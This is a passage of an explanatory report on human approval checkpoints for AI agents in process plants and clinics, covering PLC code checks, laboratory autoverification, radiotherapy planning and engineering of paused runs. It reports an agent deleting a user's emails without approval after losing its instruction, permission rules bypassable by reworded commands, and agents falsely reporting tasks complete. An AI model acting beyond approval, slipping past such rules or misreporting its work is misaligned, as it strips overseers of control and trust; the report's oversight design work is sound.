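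The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its faults, so its predictions had no errors from wrong equations, bad sensors or unknown wear. A real plant's twin would have to estimate how badly the heat exchanger is clogged, and a wrong estimate could lead to approval of a feed rate that the exchanger can't handle. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how quickly simulation becomes less useful as the model becomes less accurate.

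The researchers also paused the plant while the agent generated each decision. With the digital twin, Mistral took an average of 405 seconds (about 6.8 minutes) per decision on their hardware. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed and nobody acted, the plant stopped after 6.9 minutes, so in real time the right answer would probably have arrived too late.

No person approved anything in these runs. They tested automated validation, so they can't show whether a supervisor would have caught the remaining errors or rejected good actions. Eighteen scenarios stopped the plant when the faults persisted and nobody intervened, all within about three hours and ten minutes of the first fault. A supervisor who arrived four hours after the first fault would be too late to prevent the shutdown. Such faults need an operator on call or a standing approval for specific actions, while a slow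 problem like the clogged exchanger can wait until morning.

### Checking control code

An agent can also propose a change to the plant's software. Factories run much of their equipment on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and switch motors, valves and grippers. A wrong setpoint affects one target, but an error in a PLC program can cause a fault every time a certain combination of events occurs, perhaps months after someone approved the change.

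*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a programming agent with four levels of tool access. At the lowest level it only answers questions. The next three levels let it write code on request, pass the code to a compiler when the engineer starts that step, and load the program onto the controller once the engineer confirms deployment. The agent has access to the plant's signal names, modules and existing programs, but the researchers still had to explain the physical layout to it, because a list of signals doesn't show where a conveyor belt leads.

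They demonstrated the agent on a small machine that sorts coloured metal discs. The demonstration shows that the sequence works, but they have not yet published a quantitative evaluation, so it is unclear how often the code is right. An engineer is present throughout, but the same levels would suit an unattended run. The agent could write and compile code overnight and stop before deployment. In the morning, the engineer would have to decide how much to conclude from the message that compilation succeeded.

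*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a basic check of a control program provides very little evidence that the program will do its task safely. The researchers gave language models 100 control tasks and ran the resulting programs on simulated equipment under 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. A preliminary check tested whether each program had a valid structure and used the right inputs and outputs. Among the cases that passed, between 31% and 88% failed the task or broke a safety rule, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment.

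In one typical error, the program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper takes a little longer than that, though still within its specified range, the lift goes up without the workpiece. Every command is valid and in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding anything, and a compiler would not catch this omission. In two workflows that used compilers, 44% and 40% of the cases where the code compiled still failed or broke a safety rule.

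Formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program has stated properties, looked much better. In one workflow, Kim and colleagues found that programs with verified properties succeeded in 37 of 40 cases, although these may have been easier tasks. The three failures apparently came from one program, which had to release a workpiece onto a receiver before a sensor could confirm that the receiver had it. The model treated the sensor's signal as meaning that the receiver was ready, so the program waited indefinitely for the signal before releasing the workpiece. The program still passed verification because the model had also written the properties to be verified, and they contained the same error.

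A judge that uses the same model as the agent has a similar weakness. A check is more useful if its author works independently and bases it on the original requirements. In the workpiece example, an engineer could write "the receiver holds the part within ten seconds" before seeing any code, then test the code against that requirement on a simulated machine after compilation and before deployment. The simulation also needs checking, because Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated equipment with measurements from real machines. Newer models will probably fail less often, but compiling the code still won't show whether the gripper is holding the part.

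The engineer also needs time to read the program. *Spec2Control* (2025) describes a system that turns written requirements into graphical control logic. According to Kersting and Benndorf, it got 98.6% of the connections between control strategies right across 65 test cases. Its developers still found that the diagrams were complex and needed careful inspection. Even when errors are rare, the approver has to search a large diagram to find a wrong connection.

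### Agents in working plants

Companies already describe systems in which AI proposes actions and operators decide, but most of the published evidence comes from vendors. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an article sponsored by the software company HighByte, describes an agent that proposes changes covering about 80% of the configuration work for factory data systems. The operator reviews each change and accepts or rejects it. HighByte also offers a fully autonomous mode, but its chief technology officer doesn't think the industry is ready for it.

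The 80% is a share of the work, not a success rate, and the article doesn't report how many changes operators reject. These changes affect the flow of data, and an engineer can usually reverse them more easily than a change to a reactor. The article's customer examples carry even less risk. At the drug company Bayer, an agent retrieves production reports through tools that limit which data it can request. A wrong report could mislead someone, but the agent doesn't propose changes to the process.

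Honeywell, which makes industrial control systems, reports uses closer to the equipment. In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Ford (2026) writes for the company that its software predicted possible alarms up to ten minutes ahead at a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas, and operators then decided what to do. Ford does not give the typical warning time or the number of false alarms. A trial at a Borouge petrochemical plant in the United Arab Emirates tested autonomy rather than an approval checkpoint, because the agent corrected abnormal situations itself with "minimal operator oversight".

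WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency, gives Borouge's view that the trial results indicate a potential to raise efficiency by up to 20% and cut operating costs by up to 15%. Ten months later, WAM's *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026) repeated the same potential gains from the same trial. Neither report includes a measured saving or the number of times an operator had to step in.

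Liveline Technologies, which has run AI control in car-industry plants since 2023, provides more detailed figures. In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) report process stability 28–45% better than without control and 10–25% better than with a conventional controller. All the authors work for Liveline, the data come from its own dashboards, and the uncontrolled baseline is a simulation. The system puts a new control policy into service after automated tests, without waiting for human approval, but operators can override it.

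In a six-month trial at one plant, operators overrode 23% of the policies that had passed every test of accuracy and stability. The sample was only 15 policies, and 23% of 15 is not a whole number, so the figure is best read as three or four policies. The trial is still rare evidence from a working plant that operators can find a proposal unacceptable even when it passes all the technical checks.

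Gu and colleagues treat the overrides as a problem of trust. Their normal scoring system gives half its weight to how closely a policy follows the operators' usual settings, but they had switched that part off for the trial. Penalizing unusual settings makes overrides less likely, but it can also discard a better policy because it is unfamiliar. The overrides alone don't show whether the operators had spotted a real fault or just disliked the change. To find out, a plant could record the operator's reason for each override and later run the rejected settings on its process model.

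## Preparing and checking proposed actions in clinical care

Automated checks in clinical care compare a proposed action with fixed limits, with the patient's earlier results or with a second calculation by different software. A plant can try a setpoint on a process model before anyone approves it, but a clinic has no comparable model of its patient, so nobody can simulate a month on 20 mg of lisinopril. These comparisons can cover most of the checking a blood test needs, but much less of what a drafted prescription needs.

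### Laboratory autoverification

Hospital laboratories let software release test results long before anyone used AI agents. An analyser measures a blood sample, and software compares the result with rules set by the laboratory's staff. If the result passes every rule, the software sends it to the patient's record. Otherwise it holds the result for a specialist. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute published a guideline on this practice, known as autoverification, in 2006. The software is usually not an AI agent, since it only follows fixed rules, but it is a useful precedent because it combines automatic release with a checkpoint and laboratories have measured its effects.

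Suppose the clinic's patient on lisinopril has a potassium test, because the drug can raise potassium and high potassium can disturb the heartbeat. The result is 4.9 mmol/L, up from 4.2 two months ago. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the auto-verification rules at a university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey. The software there applies all the rules at once, and this result would break one of them.

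| Rule | What makes the software hold the result | This result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Wrong readings on control samples of known concentration | Passes |
| Analyser flags | A warning from the machine, such as a clot in the sample | Passes |
| Sample condition | Signs of burst red cells, which leak potassium | Passes |
| Measuring range | A value beyond what the analyser can measure reliably | Passes |
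| Critical value | A level that could threaten the patient's life | Passes |
| Consistency | A combination that suggests a spoiled sample, such as potassium above 7 with low calcium | Passes |
| Limits | A value outside the normal range | Passes |
| Earlier result | A change of more than 14.4% within 90 days | Held: 16.7% higher |

The value is normal, but it has risen more than the rules allow. A specialist has to decide whether the drug, the patient's kidneys or a problem with the sample explains the rise. The Çanakkale software can't help with that decision, because the hospital's concerns about data security kept clinical information out of it.

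The limit on change comes from a formula for the reference change value, the smallest difference between two results that is unlikely to be chance:

$$RCV = \sqrt{2} \times Z \times \sqrt{CV_A^2 + CV_I^2}$$

Here *CV*<sub>A</sub> is the analyser's own variation and *CV*<sub>I</sub> the natural variation within one person, both in per cent. The factor √2 appears because both results vary, and *Z* is 1.96 for a 95% threshold, so about one stable patient in twenty will exceed the limit by chance. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, used such limits at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. For thyroid-stimulating hormone, with a *CV*<sub>A</sub> of 7.1% and a *CV*<sub>I</sub> of 21.2%, the formula gives a limit of about 62%. For free T4, a thyroid hormone that fluctuates less, it gives about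 29%. The check requires a result from the previous 60 days, so it can't be used for a new patient.

Between 12 March and 12 June 2022, the Beijing software processed 57,488 specimens and released 43,224 of them, or 75.2%. The evidence that it released the right ones comes from an earlier five-day trial, in which it passed 4,540 of 5,913 specimens. Two senior technologists reviewed a random sample of 151 passed specimens and found none that the software should have held. A one-in-ten sample of the held specimens contained none that it should have released. These results are reassuring, but the sample of 151 is small. If 2% of the passed specimens should have been held, a sample of that size would still have contained none of them about one time in twenty. At that error rate, about 860 of the 43,224 specimens released between March and June would have been released wrongly.

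During the three months of routine use, the team rechecked only held specimens. Of the 381 in the sample, 36 (9.4%) had broken only the range limits, which the team concluded were too strict. The others needed a repeat test or a closer look at the patient's other results. After the team adjusted the limits, the software released 77.8% of 17,812 specimens, and the median turnaround time fell from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes. Rechecking held results can reveal unnecessary holds, but a laboratory has to keep sampling released results to find any that should have been held. Siemens Healthineers supplied the analysers and the software, and employs two of the study's authors.

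A hospital in Shenyang, China, tested its software for blood-clotting tests more thoroughly. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, ran the software alongside two human reviewers before it could release any results. In the first month it passed five of 13,949 samples that the reviewers would have held, probably because they contained tiny clots that the analyser had missed. Each value was within its limits, but the combination of slow clotting and low fibrinogen, a clotting protein, was suspicious. The team added a rule for that combination, and the reviewers found no misses among the next month's 14,295 samples. They judged 2,146 of the 3,038 samples held that month to be fine, so about seven in ten holds were unnecessary.

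In six months of routine use, the Shenyang software released 78.86% of 83,699 samples, and turnaround time fell from 126 to 101 minutes. Unlike the Çanakkale software, it can read diagnoses and drug histories. A rule based only on the normal range would release a normal clotting time, but the Shenyang software holds it if the patient takes warfarin. Warfarin slows clotting, so a normal result may mean the drug isn't working.

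Release rates can mislead readers about how much work is left for specialists. In Çanakkale, the software released 71.1% of individual results but only 21% of tubes, because the laboratory reports all the tests from a tube together and one held result is enough to involve a specialist. If each result passed independently at that rate, a tube with five tests would have an 18% chance of passing completely. Rates also depend on the test. *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* (Roland, Yakimec and colleagues, 2022) reports that software at Vancouver General Hospital released 97.2% of basic blood counts but 88.3% of counts that also sorted the white cells by type. A high rate isn't evidence of safety, because it may come from healthy patients or loose rules.

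Çinpolat compared turnaround in one month before autoverification and an equivalent month after it, when staffing, machines and numbers of tests were similar. The median fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones. The share of results that missed the laboratory's targets (75 minutes for urgent tests and 240 for routine ones) fell only slightly, from 6.4% to 5.8%. Other changes at the hospital could explain part of the improvement. The hospital also didn't compare the software's decision with a specialist's on every sample, so nobody knows how often it released a wrong result.

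One problem came to light during the six months of validation, when staff could see beside each result whether the software would have released it. Unstable voltage and changes in the water supply had slightly shifted some results for electrolytes, the group that includes potassium. The shifts were too small to break any rule, so the software kept approving the results until a person noticed. The laboratory then narrowed the limits.

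All of this establishes only whether a result is believable. An accurate potassium of 5.0 may still be a reason to lower the lisinopril dose, and the clinician has to decide whether to do so.

### Automated radiotherapy planning

A radiotherapy plan is a proposed treatment that sets the angles, shapes and strengths of the beams used to irradiate a tumour. Someone first outlines the target (the area to treat) and the nearby organs on a CT scan. A planner then looks for an arrangement of beams that gives the target enough radiation while sparing the organs. Software can now do both steps without a person, though it usually follows a fixed sequence rather than acting as an agent.

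The approval checkpoints in the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool for clinics with few specialists, depend on the difficulty of the case. Court, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) describe two workflows in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning*. For simple treatments, the physician chooses the target and dose at the start, and the software then produces both the outlines and the plan for review. For treatments that fit the beams tightly around the target, the physician must correct and approve the outlines before planning begins, because a small error in an outline would carry over into the plan. In head and neck cancer, the physician must also draw the visible tumour by hand. According to *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, users also verify the prescription and the CT scan before the software starts planning.

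The tool checks many of its outlines and beam shapes with a second algorithm, which uses a different method or a differently designed AI model so the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. This avoids the weakness of a judge that runs on the same model as the agent. But Court and colleagues don't use a second algorithm for targets, because they expect differences there to reflect treatment philosophy rather than error. The clinic must also recalculate the radiation dose in its own planning system.

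*Real-Time AI-Based Radiotherapy Planning for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer chain of checks at a cancer centre in Guangzhou, used in treating cancer behind the nose. Software outlines the tumour and organs, a physician reviews the outlines, and an AI model produces a plan in about three and a half minutes. A physician and a physicist then review the plan and adjust it if necessary. Separate software recalculates the dose, and at least 95% of the points compared must agree to within roughly 3% in dose or 3 mm in position. During treatment, a detector measures the radiation that leaves the patient's body.

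The clinicians accepted 225 of 237 plans (94.9%) after a single automated run. Of the other twelve, seven gave the target too much radiation, three exceeded a dose limit for an organ, and two needed small changes to the outlines. All the plans passed the dose checks. The same manufacturer supplied the treatment machine and the software that recalculated the dose, and some of its staff co-wrote the study. The checking algorithm was separate, but a check from another company would be more independent.

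Dose checks can't detect a target in the wrong place. If the outline leaves out part of the tumour, they will still confirm that the machine delivers the planned dose to the wrong area. In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026) prepared two plans for each of 22 prostate cancer patients in Heidelberg, one conventional and one fully automated, and asked physicians to judge them without knowing which was which. The automated targets were consistently smaller, with a median volume of 54.2 cm³ compared with 68.3 cm³ for the conventional ones. The physicians preferred the conventional plan for 11 patients and the automated one for four, but every plan they selected passed its technical quality checks.

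The software's smaller targets weren't necessarily wrong. It used only CT, while the staff who drew the conventional targets could consult MRI scans for ten patients and specialised PET scans for five. But in three patients the automated target overlapped an organ, and physicians rejected the plan. Preparation took about nine minutes with the software and 87 minutes with the conventional workflow.

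A planning contest for prostate cancer provides further evidence that software shouldn't be used to evaluate its own output. Physician's Weekly (2024) reported that the best entry met every minimum objective in four of ten cases when the judges used its own outlines, but in only one of ten when they used outlines that experts had agreed on. The rules barred participants from checking their results, but 69% said they had done so.

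Acceptance rates suggest that outlining is the weaker step. At Stanford, a physician approves the outlines and a script then does most of the planning. In *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026), five physicians judged ten automated and ten manual plans for head and neck cancer without knowing which were which. *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* describes a similar comparison, with 20 patients, three reviewers and outlines drawn by people.

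| Cancer | Outlines for the automated plan | Automated plans acceptable | Manual or conventional plans acceptable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck | Approved by a physician | 94% | 86% | Kovalchuk and colleagues |
| Prostate | Drawn by people | 97% | 92% | *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* |
| Prostate | Drawn by software | 86% | 95% | Neugebauer and colleagues |

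Automated plans did better than manual ones when people had drawn or approved the outlines, and worse when software had done everything. This evidence is weak because there were so few patients, but it supports the order of review that Neugebauer and colleagues propose. The physician checks the outlines first. If they are wrong, the physician corrects them and the software makes a new plan, which makes the old dose irrelevant. If only the dose is unacceptable, a planner makes a new plan using conventional methods.

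"Acceptable" has no settled meaning either. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, recommend a five-point scale, from unusable to usable without changes, to distinguish plans that need a minor correction from those a physician would merely have drawn in another style. In tests of the Radiation Planning Assistant, physicians would have used 99% of the more complex cervical cancer plans unchanged, but only 44% of the plans for breast cancer after a mastectomy. Including plans that needed minor edits raised the breast figure to 91%. Ratings also varied by reviewer. Three oncologists found the tool's outlines of lymph nodes in the neck usable as drawn or with minor edits in 72–100% of cases, while a fourth found them usable in only 12%.

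Physicists disagree about how much people should intervene before the final approval. In *Parallel/Opposed* (2026), a debate edited by Wang, Cardenas argues for software that gets routine plans right the first time, and Harms for software that planners work with and adjust. Both cite a breast cancer study in which 74% of AI plans met every goal, and 86% did so after small adjustments. Staff also adjusted 35% of the plans that already met every goal. Harms values this judgement, while Cardenas sees it as a source of needless variation. The study can't settle this, because a plan can meet every goal without being the best one for a particular patient. For example, Harms points out that a patient with scarred lungs may need extra protection for healthy lung tissue, which a standard automated plan might not provide. Both accept that clinicians must approve the final plan.

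Most of these systems start when staff submit a case, and the Guangzhou system runs while the patient is in the treatment room. The clearest description of overnight use is in *Taking automated radiotherapy planning to the next level*, by Kirby, West and Wheeler. At a cancer centre in Newcastle, England, staff add prostate patients to a queue once the outlines are ready, and a script on a server works through it with nobody present. Each plan takes about 20 minutes. Kirby and colleagues put the capacity at about 30 patients during working hours and 200 outside them, when the script can use several software licences at once. These figures are capacities, not numbers of patients treated. The server could easily produce plans faster than physicians can review them, since a physician who spent ten minutes on each of 200 plans would need more than 33 hours.

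Stanford's script sets up the beams and goals in under five minutes, then stops so that a planner can correct them before the main calculation, which takes 50 to 60 minutes on a standard workstation. In an overnight queue, a planner could review the setup in the evening, so that a misplaced beam wouldn't waste the night's work.

### Agents that summarise records and draft orders

Newer systems use language models to read patient records and write summaries or orders. *The Daily Dose* (Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs unattended at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. At 5:00 every morning, a script looks up the day's appointments for each participating radiation oncologist and starts an agent that reads the patients' records. The agent writes a short summary for each visit and, for new patients, searches for clinical trials they might join. The physician receives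 everything in one email. If a process fails, the software retries it up to three times.

The agent places no orders, so there is no approval checkpoint, and no person checks the summaries before they reach the physician. Of 110 users, 55 answered a survey after the first month. Fifteen estimated that they saved at least ten minutes a day, and 12 that they saved no time. Some reported that summaries were wrong or missed critically important information, or that the agent suggested trials for which the patient didn't qualify. The survey didn't measure how often these errors happened. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than those now available.

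One of the system's safeguards is a standard sentence stating that there isn't enough information for a summary, but the agent itself decides when to use it. If another hospital's scan is missing from the record, the agent may have plenty of information and still leave out the most important fact. Some users asked for better access to outside records.

At Advocate Health, another US hospital group, agents summarise a patient's history, medicines and notes for pharmacists who verify medication orders, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026). Other agents help prepare patients for infusions (drugs given through a drip). The pharmacist still verifies the order, but now relies partly on what the agent included in the summary. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) calls these agents autonomous,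 but doesn't explain whether a schedule, a new order or a member of staff starts them.

HLTH also reports that ECU Health, in North Carolina, saves about 20 hours of chart review a week with summaries for nurses who arrange patient transfers. The hospital group says the agent has produced no hallucinations (invented statements). It doesn't explain how it counted them, and the count wouldn't include omissions, such as an allergy missing from a summary.

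*Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an agent that listens to the appointment and drafts orders for tests, scans, prescriptions and referrals, which the physician reviews and approves. This is an approval checkpoint, but not in an unattended run. The physician has just heard the conversation and can notice at once if a draft order is for a scan of the wrong knee. Physicians can also request a briefing on their way to the examination room, according to Oracle's *AI Agents for Healthcare*. The clinician who opens the clinic agent's renewals at 08:00 has not just heard the patient and did not request the work, and clinicians sometimes miss errors in AI drafts even under better conditions.

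### How far software can check before a clinician looks

Laboratory software can act with the least human approval because its results can be checked against known values. Staff measure a control sample of known concentration to tell whether the analyser is working correctly, and a patient's new results can also be compared with earlier ones. A laboratory can therefore release most results without human review, as long as it keeps checking a sample of them.

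In radiotherapy, software can check a dose by recalculating it, but it has no comparable reference for checking the edge of a tumour. Locating that edge on a CT scan is partly a matter of interpretation, and the physician also has to weigh the risk of missing cancer cells against the harm to a nearby organ. Every plan therefore needs a physician's approval, and the physician's time is better spent reviewing the target than repeating dose calculations that independent software has already checked.

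The harness can compare each number in a summary or drafted order with the record. It should display the source next to the draft, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Omissions are much harder to check, because the checker has to read the whole record and decide what is important, repeating the agent's work. A second model can attempt this, but neither model can find a fact missing from the record.

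For the lisinopril renewal, software can confirm that the dose matches the medication list, that the kidney test is recent and that no other listed drug interacts dangerously with it. It could also flag that potassium has risen from 4.2 to 4.9. The record may not show that the patient gets dizzy when standing up, has been skipping tablets or hopes to become pregnant, which is usually a reason to stop the drug. A clinician who knows the patient may suspect one of these but can't confirm it from the record, so the proposal has to wait until someone phones the patient.

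## Stopping the run and holding it safely until someone answers

The lisinopril renewal may have to wait a day or two while the clinic tries to reach the patient by phone. During that time the agent must be unable to send the prescription, and the run must be able to continue afterwards even if the server has restarted. Neither should depend on the language model.

### Why an instruction can't stop the run

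In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents on a personal computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but that in Yue's real inbox the agent deleted messages without asking. Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and that the agent lost the instruction to wait.

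Yue couldn't stop the agent by phone and had to run to the computer. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the agent's apology, which mentions hundreds of emails and a new rule in its memory file to get approval first. But a memory file is only text for the model to read, and the agent could still delete emails, so this could happen again.

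Anthropic describes a similar weakness in its coding tool, Claude Code. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, a second model blocks matching actions. That model rereads the conversation for each check, so the block can be lost if compaction removes the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. Rules that match the wording of a command can still have gaps. In one of the tool's settings, the agent can run commands in forms that the rules don't recognise.

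Giving the agent no way to carry out the action is safer. The plant agent's account can read sensor history and add proposals to the approval queue, but it has no password for changing a setpoint. A separate program, the executor, holds that password and accepts only proposals that an authorised person has approved. The agent therefore cannot change the feed even if it loses all its instructions.

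This only works if the agent can't bypass it. The agent must not be able to mark its own proposals as approved or edit the executor, and it needs its own account. Claude Code's scheduled tasks, for example, act through their owner's account on GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitHub can restrict changes to important code, but Anthropic warns that the restriction won't stop a run if the owner's access can bypass it. If the plant agent logged in as the engineer who set it up, it would have all of that engineer's rights.

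### The halt, step by step

The software first saves the run's state: the conversation, the results so far and the exact action that needs approval. LangChain, which makes the agent framework LangGraph, recommends storing this in a database, because anything in working memory disappears when the server restarts. (Engineers also call such a saved state a "checkpoint", which has nothing to do with approval.)

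The process can then shut down. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* (2026), an example from a company that makes software for long-running programs, a waiting run uses no computing power and its timer survives a crash. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes waits of months or years. A four-hour wait should therefore use almost no computing power for the plant agent.

The software saves the proposal before notifying the approver, so a quick reply can't arrive before there is anything to approve. The reply has to include the proposal's identifier. Temporal's example ignores a decision whose identifier doesn't match the pending request. LangGraph needs more care if a step contains several questions, because it matches answers to questions by their order. If the order changed during the wait, the supervisor's approval of Thursday's cleaning could authorise the feed cut.

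In pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

```
when the agent submits an action:
    id = new unique identifier
    save run state and action under id, with status "waiting"
    notify the approver
    set a timer for the deadline
    shut down the process

when a decision arrives for id:
    check that this person may approve this action
    change status from "waiting" to "approved" or "rejected"
    if approved, start the executor with id

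when the timer ends for id:
    change status from "waiting" to "cancelled"
    alert the fallback contact

executor, given id:
    change status from "approved" to "executing"
    check that the facts still hold; if not, cancel
    send the saved action, with id attached
    save the result, set status to "done", resume the run
```

If a proposal no longer has the status that a change expects, the change must fail and stop that part of the procedure. Suppose the supervisor clicks "approve" just as the timer ends. Both events try to change the status from "waiting", but only one can succeed, so the plant never executes a cancelled proposal. The database has to check and change the status in a single operation, because otherwise two processes could both read "waiting" before either changed it.

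The executor sends the action as saved instead of having the model generate it again. A command regenerated at 06:10 might differ slightly from the one the supervisor approved.

### Carrying out the action only once

Resuming a run can repeat work done before the pause. LangGraph resumes from the beginning of the step that contained the pause. If that step created a draft maintenance order and then asked for approval, resuming would create a second draft. LangChain therefore recommends putting such actions after the pause or in a separate step, or making them harmless to repeat.

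Agent frameworks differ in whether they repeat finished work when a stopped run resumes, and their documentation isn't always reliable. Khan (2026) tested five frameworks in *Resume Means Resume* and found that no two behaved alike. LangGraph didn't repeat finished tasks after a pause for approval, but it did after a forced crash. CrewAI repeated finished work although its documentation says it doesn't. Anyone building a checkpoint should stop a test run halfway, restart it and count how often each action happens.

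A single approval can also trigger an action several times, for example if the supervisor's browser sends the approval twice and two servers each pick up a copy. Khan had several processes resume the same paused run at once, and in 36 of 40 test settings every process carried out the action. A second approval did nothing if it arrived after the first had finished, so an ordinary test that sends one approval after another would miss the fault. Slower actions left more time for a duplicate to get through. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in a shared database before doing anything else, as the executor does in the pseudocode.

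The claim doesn't help if the connection fails after the executor has sent the command. Suppose the executor sends the maintenance order to the purchasing system at 06:10 and gets no reply. The order may have been lost, it may still be on its way, or it may have arrived and only the reply was lost. Resending it could create a duplicate, but without a resend there may be no order at all.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well AI agents handle not knowing whether an action took effect, using nine models and 25,930 simulated tasks such as charging customers and sending emails. The six strongest models usually checked before trying again. When only the reply was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56%, because they checked too early, found nothing and sent it again.

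Li proves that checking can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. An agent that finds no order can't tell whether the order was lost or delayed. If it always sends a new one within ten minutes, it will create a duplicate whenever the original takes longer than that to appear. When requests could take up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still failed in 16% of cases.

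The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the sender attaches to every attempt at the same action. If the purchasing system has already processed that key, it returns the original result and doesn't place another order. In Li's tests, making every service accept keys cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that used the original key produced a duplicate. It is therefore best for the executor to attach the key, since the model may omit it or generate a new one.

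*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates a key from the action itself:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent}, \text{type of action}, \text{content}, \text{time period})$$

A hash is a short code that changes if any of its inputs changes. The time period distinguishes this renewal of ninety lisinopril tablets from an identical one in three months. When a run waits for approval, the software must calculate the key once and save it with the proposal. If it recalculated the key after a four-hour wait, the time period might have changed, and the purchasing system would treat a retry as a new order. A random identifier saved the same way avoids this problem.

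Some actions are harmless to repeat. Setting the feed to 11.4 tonnes an hour twice has the same effect as setting it once, but reducing it by 0.6 twice would bring it down to 10.8. The proposal should therefore give the final value. Even then, a late duplicate could undo a newer change. If the supervisor had since raised the feed to 11.7 by hand, the duplicate would set it back to 11.4.

If the receiving system doesn't accept keys, the executor should leave the status at "executing" and ask a person to check what happened. The agent's own report isn't a reliable substitute for that check, because in 90% of Li's cases with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task.

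### When nobody answers

If the approver doesn't respond, the software can keep waiting, send a reminder, pass the proposal to someone else, cancel it or go ahead. Most organisations will need several of these in sequence. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24 and stops waiting after seven days. The sample code only logs "Escalating to manager", so a developer still has to write the code that contacts the manager. Temporal's example cancels after five minutes by default. That suits a demonstration but would cancel everything the plant agent proposed overnight.

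Deadlines should come from the action. The plant's proposal is for a feed cut at 06:30, so it has no use after that. For the clinic, suppose the agent finishes on Monday night, when the patient has nine tablets left, and the pharmacy needs two working days. The last tablet is for Wednesday of the following week, so someone has to decide by that Monday. Possible schedules, with invented times, are:

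| | Plant: cut the feed | Clinic: renew lisinopril |
|---|---|---|
| Request ready | 02:00 | Monday, 22:30 |
| Approver available | 06:00 | Tuesday, 08:00 |
| Remind | 06:10 | Tuesday, 16:00 |
| Pass on | 06:20, to the production manager | Wednesday, 08:00, to a second clinician |
| Cancel | 06:30 | The following Monday, 12:00 |
| After cancelling | Agent reads the plant again and makes a new proposal | Receptionist phones the clinician on call |

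Cancelling is the usual default because silence is not evidence that the action is safe. The approver may be ill, may not have received the notification, or may have read the proposal and been unsure. If the software went ahead anyway, the checkpoint would only let people stop an action, not require their approval for it. Waiting indefinitely is safer than going ahead, but old proposals stay in the queue, where someone may approve them after the facts have changed.

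Cancelling is usually cheaper too. In the earlier plant example, one proposal in fifty was wrong and a wrong one cost €20,000, so going ahead without approval has an expected loss of €400. Cancelling costs €120 if it delays the feed cut by four more hours at €30 an hour.

The comparison changes when doing nothing is dangerous. If another four hours at full feed carried a 10% risk of a shutdown that costs €50,000, cancelling would have an expected loss of €5,000. That would justify waking someone up, but the agent still shouldn't go ahead on its own judgment that the matter is urgent, because its estimate of the danger may be wrong. To act in such a case, the agent needs a standing approval like the one for small feed cuts.

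How long the plant can wait depends on how fast the process is drifting. The cooling valve went from 55% to 80% open in three weeks, about 1.2 percentage points a day. At that rate the valve would take more than 12 days to reach 95%, so a four-hour wait hardly matters. If a cooling pump were failing and the valve were opening by five points an hour, it would reach 95% at 05:00, an hour before the supervisor arrives.

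### Safe holding states

A safe holding state is one in which the plant or the patient can remain until the deadline without harm and without further action by the agent. The agent that raised the problem stops monitoring when its process shuts down, so it will not detect a later change, such as the cooling valve starting to open faster at 03:00.

The plant's holding state is the last feed rate that a person approved, 12.0 tonnes an hour, with the ordinary controllers and the safety system working as usual. If the valve reaches 90% open, a separate alarm phones the operator on call and starts a new run, which may cut the feed by up to 0.3 tonnes an hour under the standing approval. With the failing pump, the alarm would go off at 04:00, an hour before the valve reached 95%.

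The run must also stop at a point where the plant can safely stay. Suppose the agent proposes lowering both the reactor's feed and its heating. If it lowered the feed and then waited for approval to lower the heating, the reactor would get too much heat for the reduced feed all night. The agent should ask for approval of both changes together, before it makes either one.

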